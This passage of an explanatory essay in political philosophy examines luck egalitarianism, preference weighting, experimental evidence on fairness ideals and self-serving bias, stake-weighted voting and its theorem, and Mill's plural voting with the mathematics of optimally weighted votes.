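Another group of philosophers, now called luck egalitarians, tries to combine equality with respect for choice. They think people should bear the results of choices they are responsible for, but not of circumstances they couldn't control. Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal savings. She keeps hers, and he spends his on a boat. If he could demand half of her savings, she would be paying for his boat. Ben's position would be different if lightning had burned down his house. Ronald Dworkin called that "brute luck", as opposed to "option luck", which comes from gambles a person could have declined.

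Elizabeth Anderson attacked this view in 1999. In one of her cases, an uninsured driver negligently causes a crash. If people must bear the results of their choices, an ambulance crew could apparently leave him by the road. One reply is that the crew should save him and he should pay higher premiums later. This works for the driver but not for another of Anderson's cases, people who give up paid work to look after relatives. Their choice made them poor, but billing them for it would be perverse because other people benefit from the care they give.

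It is also hard to tell how much of a choice is the person's own. The economist John Roemer proposed judging each person's choices against those of people in similar circumstances. If steelworkers typically smoke for 30 years and professors for 8, a steelworker who smoked for 30 years and a professor who smoked for 8 count as equally responsible for their illnesses. The method is workable, but whoever chooses which circumstances to include largely determines the result. If they included every cause of smoking, nobody would count as responsible for smoking.

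### Does wanting it more count?

None of these criteria depends on how strongly people want things. When friends share a cake, the last slice often goes to whoever wants it most, which seems fine, but in 1975 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a reason not to rely on strength of desire much beyond such cases. A man might be willing to go without decent food to build a monument to his god. He wants the monument more than the food, but his claim to other people's help in building it is no stronger than his claim to their help would be if he were hungry. Strong desire seems to justify a larger share mostly because it is often good evidence that something matters to a person's life.

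Expensive tastes make the idea harder to defend. Dworkin imagined Louis, who is as satisfied as everyone else until he sets out to acquire a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. If the aim is equal satisfaction, Louis must get more money. If a unit of enjoyment costs Ben 3 and Ada 1, equal enjoyment requires giving Ben 9,000 of their 12,000. Dworkin thought this unfair to people like Ada and concluded that everyone should get a fair share of resources and pay for their tastes out of it. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treated like handicaps.

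Cohen agreed about Louis, who chose his taste, but not about people who couldn't help developing theirs. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which is expensive. Paul hates fishing and couldn't help coming to love photography, so Cohen thought he had a claim to extra money. Dworkin answered that people can't sensibly regard their own convictions about what is worthwhile as bad luck. Cohen replied that Paul's bad luck was that photography is expensive, not that he loves it. That seems right, but it would be very hard to act on. Someone would have to find out which tastes people could have avoided, and everyone with an expensive taste would have a reason to call it unavoidable.

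Some preferences are about how other people should fare. Dworkin called these external preferences and argued in 1977 that a sum of preferences shouldn't include them. Suppose a town can build either a pool or a theatre. Forty people would use the pool and 45 the theatre, while 15 would use neither but vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 to 45, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin described this as counting the swimmers twice. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, pointed out that this isn't double counting, because each of the 15 counts once, like everyone else.

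Hart's arithmetic is right, but Dworkin's worry still has some force. The swimmers got their pool partly because they were popular, and the result would look much worse if the 15 had admired a racial group instead of a sport. However, a mother's preference about her son's school is also external, and ignoring it would be absurd, so a rule that excluded all external preferences would exclude too much.

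Discounting malicious preferences is easier to justify. Imagine a crowd of 1,000 people who would each get one unit of pleasure from a humiliation that deprives its victim of 500. The total favours the humiliation. Cutting the weight of such pleasures to a tenth would protect the victim from this crowd but not from one of 10,000, so only a weight of zero protects the victim from a crowd of any size. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. The members of the crowd keep their moral standing, and their other preferences still count. Excluding resentment is more doubtful, because someone who resents a colleague's unearned bonus may have a legitimate complaint about unfairness, which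 an outsider may find hard to tell from envy.

Deprivation creates the opposite problem, because it can lead people to want too little. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they can't get. He cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows were very unlikely to be healthier. If shares followed the strength of people's complaints, the widows would get almost nothing.

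Officials who correct for this risk overruling people who know their own lives better. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and they reasonably resent being told that they have merely adjusted. A cautious response is to let people's modest demands guide what they receive without reducing their share. Officials could then offer the widows medical care and let them decide whether to accept it.

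### How many people hold which view

*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that separated three views of fair division. Each of the 96 participants, all first-year students at a Norwegian business school, began with 300 kroner, about 50 dollars. A random draw determined whether any money they invested would double or quadruple. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games with different partners. They then proposed how to divide what each pair had produced, and another random draw selected the proposal that took effect.

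The three views give different answers because people chose how much to invest, but their rate of return was a matter of luck. Suppose Ada invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200, while Ben invests 200 at the high rate and produces 800.

| Fairness ideal | Basis of the shares | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal division | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Investment, 1:2 | 333 | 667 |
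| Libertarian | Income produced, 1:4 | 200 | 800 |

The students also wanted money for themselves. On average they offered their partners 27 per cent of the total, and 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals would require, so the researchers couldn't tell which ideal each student held. They instead fitted a statistical model in which people weigh their own income against how far the split is from their ideal. They used the way offers changed with investments and rates of return to estimate that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians.

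The standard errors on the two larger groups are about 9 percentage points, so the experiment can't show which is bigger. The evidence that all three groups exist is stronger, because leaving out any one made the model fit much worse.

Cappelen and several colleagues later removed self-interest from the design by asking people with no stake in the outcome to divide money between two workers. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study on 7 September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, although the researchers collected the data in 2018. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* describes the set-up. One worker had earned 6 dollars and the other nothing. Each participant could keep this split, change it to 4.50 and 1.50, or give each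 worker 3. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided who got the 6 dollars, and others that the money had gone to the more productive worker. In a third group, a lottery had also decided, but redistribution wasted half of whatever the participant took from the winner.

The researchers measured the inequality people left in place on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal pay and 1 means one worker keeps everything. It averaged 0.366 after a lottery, 0.678 when the better worker had won and 0.417 when redistribution was wasteful. The source of the inequality therefore mattered far more than the cost of removing it. Since nobody could score above 1, at least 37 per cent must have left the lottery winner with more money, and no more than about 32 per cent could have equalised pay when one worker had performed better.

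The team sorts people into egalitarians, who divide equally even when performance differs; libertarians, who accept inequality even from luck; and meritocrats, who accept it only from performance. Meritocrats are most common in the West. Almås and colleagues reported in 2022 that, across 60 countries, the share of meritocrats has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per head, though nobody knows which causes which. The libertarian view is most common in China and India, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. Participants in Norway left the least inequality in place and participants in China the most. An earlier comparison found about as many meritocrats in the United States as in Norway, but far more libertarians in the United States and far more egalitarians in Norway.

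These results cast doubt on the claim that "everybody agrees that hard work deserves more", but they are less informative about why people disagree. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out that "luck" means different things in different countries, and that people in some cultures believe nothing happens without a meaning. "Merit" in these experiments also means performance on a task, which depends on both effort and talent, so a meritocrat in this sense may or may not share Rawls's doubts about talent.

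### Favouring the standard that suits you

People also tend to think the fairest standard is the one that pays them more. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis, who asked people to imagine that one person had worked 7 hours for 25 dollars and another had worked 10 hours. Participants thought fair pay for the 10 hours was 35.24 dollars if they had worked them themselves, but 30.29 dollars if the other person had. Pay in proportion to hours would have been 35.71 dollars, so the first answer is almost exactly proportional, while the second is about halfway between proportional pay and equal pay of 25 dollars.

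Babcock and Loewenstein ran a series of experiments in which pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit, with a motorcyclist suing a driver for 100,000 dollars. In the 1997 version, both students read the same 27 pages of evidence, guessed what a real judge had awarded, and had half an hour to settle while their legal fees mounted. If they failed, the judge's award of 30,560 dollars applied. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost 22,000 dollars higher than the defendants', and 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Their guesses differed by less than 5,000 dollars on average, and only 1 of 23 pairs failed to settle.

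In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Listing weaknesses worked much better, but the experiment was small, and the participants were business students who may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They were also predicting a judge's figure that already existed. Ada and Ben have no such figure to predict, so it's less clear that listing weaknesses would help them agree about need and contribution.

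Professional negotiators show the bias too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania. Both sides in such negotiations appeal to pay in comparable districts, but the districts the unions named as comparable paid more than those the school boards named.

The Norwegian students behaved differently. By always picking whichever ideal suited them, they could have justified keeping an average of 59 per cent in games where the ideals disagreed, compared with 50 per cent where all three called for an equal split. They actually kept 73 and 71 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that such opportunism wasn't widespread. One possible explanation is that their games gave each student a few plain numbers, whereas 27 pages of evidence are easy to read selectively.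 The students also took far more than any of the three ideals allowed, so many may not have felt much need for an excuse.

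## More say for those with more at stake

Need, contribution and desert are mostly reasons to give someone more money, medicine or honour. But Tomlin's club founders are dividing votes, which people don't need in the way they need medicine. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend one way to divide power over a decision, which is in proportion to people's stakes in it.

The principle determines who gets a vote as well as how much each vote counts. It gives some vote to everyone with something at stake and none to anyone else. Including everyone with a stake is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl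 thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had awkward consequences. People who pay more tax might get more say, for example. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept consequences of this kind, and even favour some sort of world government for global problems. They also think existing practice follows the principle more closely than it follows equality. For example, towns decide local matters without asking the rest of the country. National elections give citizens equal votes, but that also fits the principle if citizens have roughly equal stakes in the outcome.

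### Respect and autonomy

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three arguments for their principle. The first is equal respect, which is also the usual argument for equal votes. They think it supports equal votes only when people have about the same amount at stake. Suppose a country votes on whether to close one village's school. If everyone has one vote, the villagers have to submit to millions of people who will barely notice the result. Every other village is in the same position, so the system gives them all the same low level of respect.

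The second argument is based on autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. A person should decide alone on matters that concern only her. By extension, people with more at stake in a shared decision should have more control over it. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three people and three decisions. Each decision matters enormously to one person and very little to the other two.

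Suppose Ada and Ben have taken on a third partner, Clara, and the three vote on three proposals. Under each proposal, a different partner gains 10 and the other two lose 3 each. With one vote each, they reject every proposal by two to one. If their votes match their stakes, every proposal passes by 10 to 6, and each partner ends up 4 better off.

This works so well because the partners take turns having the large stake. If Ada stood to gain 10 from each of the three proposals, she would win every vote and finish 30 ahead, while Ben and Clara would each lose 9. The total would still be higher than if nothing had passed, but Ben and Clara would have had no control over anything, so autonomy is a weak argument for the result.

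### The theorem

The third argument for stake-weighted voting is that it leads to better outcomes, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem to support this claim. One of the proposals benefits Ada by 10 and harms Ben and Clara by 3 each. It fails under simple majority rule. If each partner's vote is weighted by how much the proposal affects them, it passes by 10 to 6. The margin of 4 is the amount that the proposal adds to the partners' combined interests.

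To state this generally, let Iᵢ(x) be how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be an increasing function that converts this into the number to be added up. In a vote between options x and y, the weight of person i is

wᵢ(x, y) = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Assume that everyone votes for the option that is better for their own interests. Option x then wins if the people who do better under x have more weight in total than the people who do worse. Since each weight is the size of someone's gain or loss, x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, which is when

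f(I₁(x)) + … + f(Iₙ(x)) > f(I₁(y)) + … + f(Iₙ(y))

So every option has a single total, and the option with the higher total wins any vote between two.

This removes a well-known defect of majority rule, under which majorities can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Suppose the partners must choose one of three plans, and the numbers show how well each partner would do under each.

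| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Clara | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With one vote each, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, all by two to one. With weighted votes, X beats Y by 10 to 5, Z beats Y by 6 to 4, and X beats Z by 10 to 7. This ranks the plans X, Z, Y, the same order as their totals. A cycle is impossible with these weights because it would require some plan's total to be higher than itself.

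Ada's weight is 8 in the vote between X and Y but 2 in the vote between Y and Z. An average of her stakes would understate her stake in the first vote and overstate it in the second. Someone therefore has to work out the stakes separately for every pair of options, and ten options make 45 pairs.

The function f allows the rule to favour people who are worse off. If f is the identity, the rule maximises total interest. If f is concave, rising more and more slowly, the same gain counts for more for someone who has less. Suppose f is the square root, and the original proposal would take Ada from 90 to 100 and Ben and Clara each from 12 to 9. Ada's weight is then about 0.51, and Ben and Clara have about 0.46 each. They defeat the proposal by 0.93 to 0.51, although the raw gains and losses are still 10, 3 and 3.

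The theorem is correct, but it proves less than it might seem to. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves say it is little more than another illustration of the familiar point that comparing different people's gains and losses avoids the paradoxes of voting. It is also a reason to adopt the rule only for people who already think the best option is the one with the highest total. Stake-weighted voting would let the crowd that enjoys a humiliation outvote its victim by 1,000 to 500. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle first excludes interests in harming others, but the voting rule itself does not exclude them.

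Abstention sometimes takes ordinary elections part of the way towards giving more say to those with more at stake. If 60 per cent of voters mildly favour a policy and 40 per cent strongly oppose it, the opponents win if they all vote and fewer than two thirds of the supporters bother to. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count this in favour of letting people abstain. But people also stay at home because they are ill or can't get time off work, and they may have a lot at stake.

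### Separate stakes, equal totals or priority

Supporters of the all-affected principle disagree about how to turn stakes into votes. Angell and Huseby want to set each person's weight separately for each decision. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, ask why a dual citizen may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They think everyone should have equal total voting power over the world, and that a person with stakes in several places should divide that power among those places. A third version uses the concave f from the theorem, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

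The three versions can give very different results. Suppose Ada has a stake of 8 in each of four decisions, while Ben has a stake of 4 in the first and none in the others. Under the equal-total version, each has 12 votes and spreads them in proportion to their stakes. For the third version, suppose Ben is so much worse off that each unit of stake counts three times as much for him.

| Version | Ada's votes on the first decision | Ben's votes on the first decision |
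|---|---|---|
| Separate stakes | 8 | 4 |
| Equal totals | 3 | 12 |
| Extra weight for the worse off | 8 | 12 |

The equal-total version is hard to defend here. Ada has twice as much at stake as Ben in the first decision, but she gets a quarter as many votes because three other decisions also affect her. If Ada is disabled and the four decisions concern her transport, housing, care and benefits, dividing her votes among them seems to penalize her for depending on public services. Goodin and Tanasoca compare having many interests to having expensive tastes. Angell and Huseby's reply seems right: Ben loses nothing when Ada votes on a decision that doesn't affect him.

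Angell and Huseby also object that, under the equal-total version, votes matter for their own sake and not for what they do in people's lives. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both come to care about Australia's border rules after falling in love with Australians. Since France is the more powerful country, Albert's vote already gives him more power over the world, so he would get less say than Brita in Australia. That seems unfair if the Australian rules matter equally to both of them. They admit that the example is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca don't give a clear account of how to measure a country's power.

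Their objection to the third version is less successful. Angell and Huseby read it as measuring a person's stake by how far she falls short of what justice would give her, and they object that someone barely affected by a decision could then outweigh someone whose whole life depends on it, just because the first person is slightly worse off. But in the theorem's formula, a person's weight is always a difference between the two options. Suppose a decision would raise Ben from 9 to 9.1 and lower Ada from 100 to 90. With the square root as f, Ada's weight is about thirty times Ben's, even though he is far worse off. And if two people start equally well off and the decision moves both in the same direction, the one it moves further always has more weight.

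They have a better objection to choosing f in advance. People disagree about how much priority the worse off should get, and democracies are supposed to settle such disagreements by voting. If someone builds the answer into the voting weights, the losing side never gets a fair chance to contest it. But Angell and Huseby's own version has a similar problem. They say the rich wouldn't dominate under it because autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. They don't say how much more, but any answer would have a similar effect to choosing an f.

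Another worry is that badly off people may vote against their own interests. Angell and Huseby imagine a poor voter who helps to elect a candidate with unjust policies, becomes poorer as a result, and so gets even more weight at the next election. The theorem avoids this problem only on the assumption that people vote for what is good for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that public deliberation will correct mistaken beliefs about policies, though they don't claim it always will.

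### Votes for property

Dahl's worry about taxpayers applies to real elections. According to *Voting Rights and Australian Local Democracy* (Goss 2017), local election rules in five of Australia's six states included property qualifications, votes for corporations and ways for one person to cast several votes. Tasmania's Local Government Act limits each voter to two votes in each municipal area.

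Defenders of stake-weighted voting reply that owning property is not the same as having a lot at stake. A landlord with ten houses in a town may care less about its bus routes than a tenant who needs the bus to get to work. In Angell and Huseby's example, a billionaire could lose a fortune on one of her many investments and still have less at stake than a small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life. Defenders concede that some rich people would end up with more influence than some poor people, but so would anyone else with many strong interests.

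I think this answers the objection to the principle but not the worry about how people would apply it, since whoever controls how stakes are measured can decide that their own interests are the ones that count. Officials can find out who owns a house far more easily than how much a bus route matters to a tenant. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that the old property qualifications for voting rested loosely on proportionality, because people assumed that only taxpayers had a stake in politics.

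Leaving power unweighted also favours the rich, at least in markets. Fung and Gray summarise an argument by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that the person with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power over it, because her alternatives are worse. A restaurant worker who needs the job to pay her rent can't hold out for long, while the owner can hire someone else. If power were proportional to stakes, measured by the effect on people's lives, the worker would gain power.

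### Measuring stakes and exaggerating them

Suppose officials ask people how much they have at stake. If Ben and Clara each say 6 when the truth is 3, they defeat Ada's proposal by 12 to 10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, weighted voting is no easier to manipulate than simple majority rule, and people do best by voting sincerely. But this doesn't help if people have already lied about their stakes.

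The equal-total version does better, because votes Ben spends on one decision are no longer available for the next. He can still save them for decisions he expects to be close, so his spending won't always match his stakes. Another way to avoid asking people is to let them give their votes away. In *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, Ade, Michelini and Vigiani model liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or pass their vote to someone else. They prove that liquid democracy gives more weight to people with higher stakes and that representative democracy doesn't. The result is a proof rather than a test with real voters, and it depends on their assumption that people's stakes in an issue influence how uncertain they are about it.

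Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, discusses a rule that authorises a decision if the people who consent to it hold at least a set fraction of the total stakes. Ada's proposal has 62.5 per cent of the stakes behind it (10 of 16), so it would pass with a threshold of one half but not two thirds. Farzulla warns that somebody has to make the stakes comparable before adding them up. This is necessary even if everyone reports their stakes honestly. Farzulla also warns that a person wrongly assigned a stake of zero is left out of the calculation.

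The measurement objection matters more when the weights are finer. Ada's proposal still passes if someone underestimates her stake by a third, so a rough measurement is enough when one person's stake is much larger than the others'. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people with more at stake to have more power in general, not in exact proportion. They also prefer to apply the principle to voting weights, even though a person's weight can differ from her power to change the result. Fung and Gray give the example of parent-teacher associations, which admit the parents and teachers of one school and leave out the rest of the town. Dahl thought the same tendency helped to explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 separate political bodies. Rules like these don't require calculating anyone's interests, so the objection has little force against them. It is much more serious if a government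 wants to give one citizen 1.4 votes and her neighbour 0.9.

Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and asking voters to do the weighing themselves. Each voter would first make a claim based partly on her own interests, then judge everyone's claims, weighing each by how much that person has at stake. Ben and Clara would then vote for Ada's proposal, because 10 is more than 6, and no official would have to assign weights. But they would have to know how much Ada stood to gain and judge it fairly, which the students in the motorcycle lawsuit couldn't do very well.

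### Why vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials could measure everyone's stakes, they could not find the best option by adding them up instead of holding a vote, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which option is better for her. A town may know that a new road will make a big difference to the twenty households beside it, but it would still need to ask them whether they would welcome the quicker journeys more than they would hate the noise.

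This reply works for rough stakes like those in the road example, but it is less convincing for the exact stakes in the theorem. To calculate the weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|, officials would normally work out how well the person does under x and under y, and they would then know which is better for her. So the more precisely they can meet the theorem's requirements, the less they learn from the vote. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey have another reason to keep voting, which is that people have an interest in running their own lives and in being recognised as able to. A town that correctly guessed what the twenty households wanted might still wrong them by not asking.

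### Do unequal votes insult people?

Anderson and Kolodny's objection to unequal votes concerns how citizens relate to each other, so a better measure of stakes wouldn't answer it. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that weighting votes by stakes leaves people equal morally, socially and as knowers, and is sometimes more just even by the standards of those who care most about equal relations.

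Giving more say to those with more at stake seems right for something like a village school. If the villagers get extra votes on it, nobody has to think that they are wiser or more important than other people, only that it is their school. Giving everyone in the country the same vote would be more insulting to the villagers.

I'm less sure about giving extra weight to the worse off. Officials would have to rate how well each citizen's life was going, and a person's number of votes could reveal her rating. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to grade ordinary adults on their moral competence, partly because a low public grade would hurt people's interest in recognition. A public record of whose life is going badly could hurt them in much the same way. A government can instead help the poor by giving them money, without revealing such ratings through their votes.

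### Affected, but with no right to decide

Some critics reject the all-affected principle itself, however votes are weighted. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, uses an example from Nozick in which four men propose to the same woman. Her decision affects all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

Weighting the votes doesn't solve the problem. If her stake is 10 and each of four suitors has a stake of 3, the suitors can require her to marry one of them by 12 to 10. Her stake might be large enough to win every time, but Stilz asks why the suitors should have any say at all. They do have a stake in her marriage, yet she has the right to decide. This is a serious difficulty for Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want to derive individual rights from their principle on the ground that only the person herself has a stake in her thoughts, movements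 or body.

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren defends the principle by limiting it to essential interests, which he takes to be developing one's abilities and governing one's own life. He argues that letting the suitors impose a marriage would violate the interests democracy exists to protect. Stilz answers that marrying the person you love is also part of developing your life, so the suitors have an essential interest too. Warren's conclusion is obviously correct, but I think Stilz is right about the reason. The woman's right to choose her own husband protects her, and that right doesn't depend on how her stake compares with the suitors'.

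Stilz extends the point to groups. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. They outnumbered its students and faculty, so they could have admitted themselves if they had all had a vote. When the Navajo Nation chooses the language of its elementary schools, textbook sellers and English teachers have money at stake, but she thinks the decision belongs to the Navajo alone. The Harvard example is less troubling for weighted votes than for equal ones, since many applicants had less at stake because they could have gone to another good university. The Navajo example is harder for weighted voting, because giving the textbook sellers even a hundredth of a vote would seem odd.

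The criticism still allows outsiders' interests to matter. Stilz thinks decision-makers often owe it to outsiders to consider their interests, but not to give them a say. A family has to respect other people's interests by educating its children and paying its taxes, but pensioners don't get to vote on whether a child learns the piano or computer programming.

Fung and Gray edited the 2024 book in which Stilz and Warren disagree, and its contributors also disagree about proportional influence. Severson (2025), in *Empowering Affected Interests*, a review of the book, notes that Christiano treats proportional influence as fundamental, that Tomer Perry resists strict proportionality, and that the book doesn't resolve the dispute. Fung and Gray suggest using the all-affected principle more modestly, as a warning sign. If a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason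 to investigate, and the remedy may be a right or a court rather than a vote.

Either remedy might work for pollution that crosses a border. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If the 30 million Peruvians want to protect their jobs and the 10 million Bolivians want clean air, a joint vote with equal weights would let the smoke continue. Stake-weighted voting would stop it if the average Bolivian had more than three times as much at stake as the average Peruvian. That may well be true of people living downwind, but it is less likely for all 10 million. Stilz thinks an international commission that heard both sides might do better, without giving either population a vote. The commission would still have to compare lost jobs in Peru with damaged lungs in Bolivia, but it could also decide that nobody has a right to damage a neighbour's lungs, however many jobs depend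 on it.

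## More say for those who know more

A person can know a lot about a decision without having much at stake in it. An epidemiologist on a remote farm may have little to fear from an epidemic and still be better than most people at judging how to stop one. Some philosophers think people like her should have extra votes, or that people who know very little about politics should have no vote.

### Mill's extra votes

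Mill made the best-known proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), arguing that almost every adult should have a vote but that better-educated people should have two or more. He expected manual labourers to become the majority of voters, and he feared both ignorant decisions and laws that favoured their class.

Mill's main argument concerns two people who disagree about some joint business. One of them has to give way, and Mill thinks it would be more unjust if that were the person with better judgment. But if a matter concerns only one of them, that person may decide it, however much wiser the other is.

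Mill admits that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thinks rough judgments about groups are possible. Without a national system of exams, he would judge by occupation. He says that a foreman is generally more intelligent than an ordinary labourer, and that a banker is likely to be more intelligent than a tradesman. People would need about three years in a qualifying job before getting extra votes, so that nobody took the job just for the votes. Graduates would also qualify, and even the poorest citizen could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary exam. Mill calls extra votes for property "supremely odious", though he would let people who already had a second vote through property keep it until a better test of education existed.

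Mill also held that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else, because they could then pass laws that favor their own class. Many scholars read the scheme as a temporary measure, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to last indefinitely. The text supports this, since Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle and says that a constitution that gives ignorance as much power as knowledge harms the citizens who live under it.

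### The argument in steps

Philosophers now call rule by the more knowledgeable "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge. Mill's version of the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some citizens are more likely than others to find the better answers.
3. A public test, such as a degree or an exam, can identify those citizens.
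4. When people share a decision, those who are more likely to be right should have more say.
5. Therefore, citizens who pass the test should have more say.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) discusses a cruder version of Mill's argument, in which a small elite should rule because only its members know the truth about politics. Mill's argument is harder to dismiss because it only requires some people to be more reliable than others.

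The philosopher Jason Brennan changes the fourth premise. By Brennan's account, David Estlund, a critic of epistocracy, answers would-be rulers with "You may know better, but who made you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, can't force anyone to follow a diet. Brennan replies in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that he doesn't have to claim that experts have a right to rule, only that incompetent people have no right to rule over others.

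Brennan compares voters with jurors. If a jury ignores the trial and convicts the defendant, he thinks the government has no right to enforce the verdict, even if it happens to be correct and the same jurors decided all their other cases well. Elections also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so he holds voters to the same standard. He discusses an exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. People who failed would have no vote, whereas Mill would let them keep one.

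The comparison with jurors leaves out how exclusion affects the person excluded. A juror dismissed for incompetence loses no control over her own life, but a citizen who fails the voting exam still has to obey laws she had no part in choosing.

### How much weight a better judge should get

If voters share a goal, there is a mathematical result that supports the fourth premise. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. A group has to choose between two options, one of which is right for everyone. Each option is equally likely to be the right one, voters judge independently, and voter i is right with probability pᵢ. The best weight for that voter is

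wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to vote for the right option as for the wrong one, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her option by 9. A vote from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of its multiplier gives the larger total to the option that is more likely to be right, and no other rule can choose the right option more often.

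Suppose one voter is right with probability 0.9 and four others with probability 0.6. Under simple majority rule, when the expert is right, at least two of the others must agree with her, which happens 82.08 per cent of the time. When she is wrong, at least three of them must outvote her, which happens 47.52 per cent of the time. The group is therefore right with probability

0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 ≈ 0.786

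With natural logarithms, the best weights are about 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each of the others. The four smaller weights add up to only about 1.62, so the expert always decides and the group is right 90 per cent of the time. Even when all four disagree with her, she is right 64 per cent of the time.

If the others keep one vote each, whole numbers of votes for the expert give these results:

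| Expert's votes | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% |
| 2, with a coin toss for ties | 83.8% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 5 | 90.0% |

Under Mill's limit, an expert with three votes can't outweigh four people with one vote each, yet the group here does only one percentage point worse than it would with the best weights.

In other ways the result fits his scheme less well. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, not one vote, and a voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which nobody proposes for citizens. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives an example with two voters who are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. The best rule ignores the first and does the opposite of what the second recommends, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

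The advantage of weighting also shrinks as the group grows. About forty voters at 0.6 with equal votes do as well as the expert, and a majority of a million would almost never be wrong. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that the theorem's conclusion holds almost surely or almost never, depending on the evidence about voters' competence, and that a majority may even be almost certain to choose wrongly. Large electorates can also go wrong when people make the same mistakes, perhaps after reading the same newspaper. Their judgments then aren't independent, so the log formula no longer gives the best weights either.

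Someone also has to find out how reliable each voter is. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when voters' competences are unknown, no single rule is best for every set of competences. If a voter has answered three questions and been right each time, the formula gives her infinite weight. For short records, they analyse a safer weight, the voter's past success rate minus one half, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert. Political voters are even harder to score than weather forecasters, whose forecasts can be checked the next day.

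### Right for whom?

The formula assumes that one option is right for everyone, which isn't true when people want different things. Suppose five neighbours, one of them a transport engineer, are choosing between two bus routes. If they all just want the faster route, the engineer should probably decide. But suppose the other four want a stop near the clinic, while she wants a short trip to work.

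A voter may be right 90 per cent of the time about which route is better for her. If that route is also better for the others in only half of such decisions, she votes for the route that is better for them with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Her vote then has a weight of zero as evidence about their interests.

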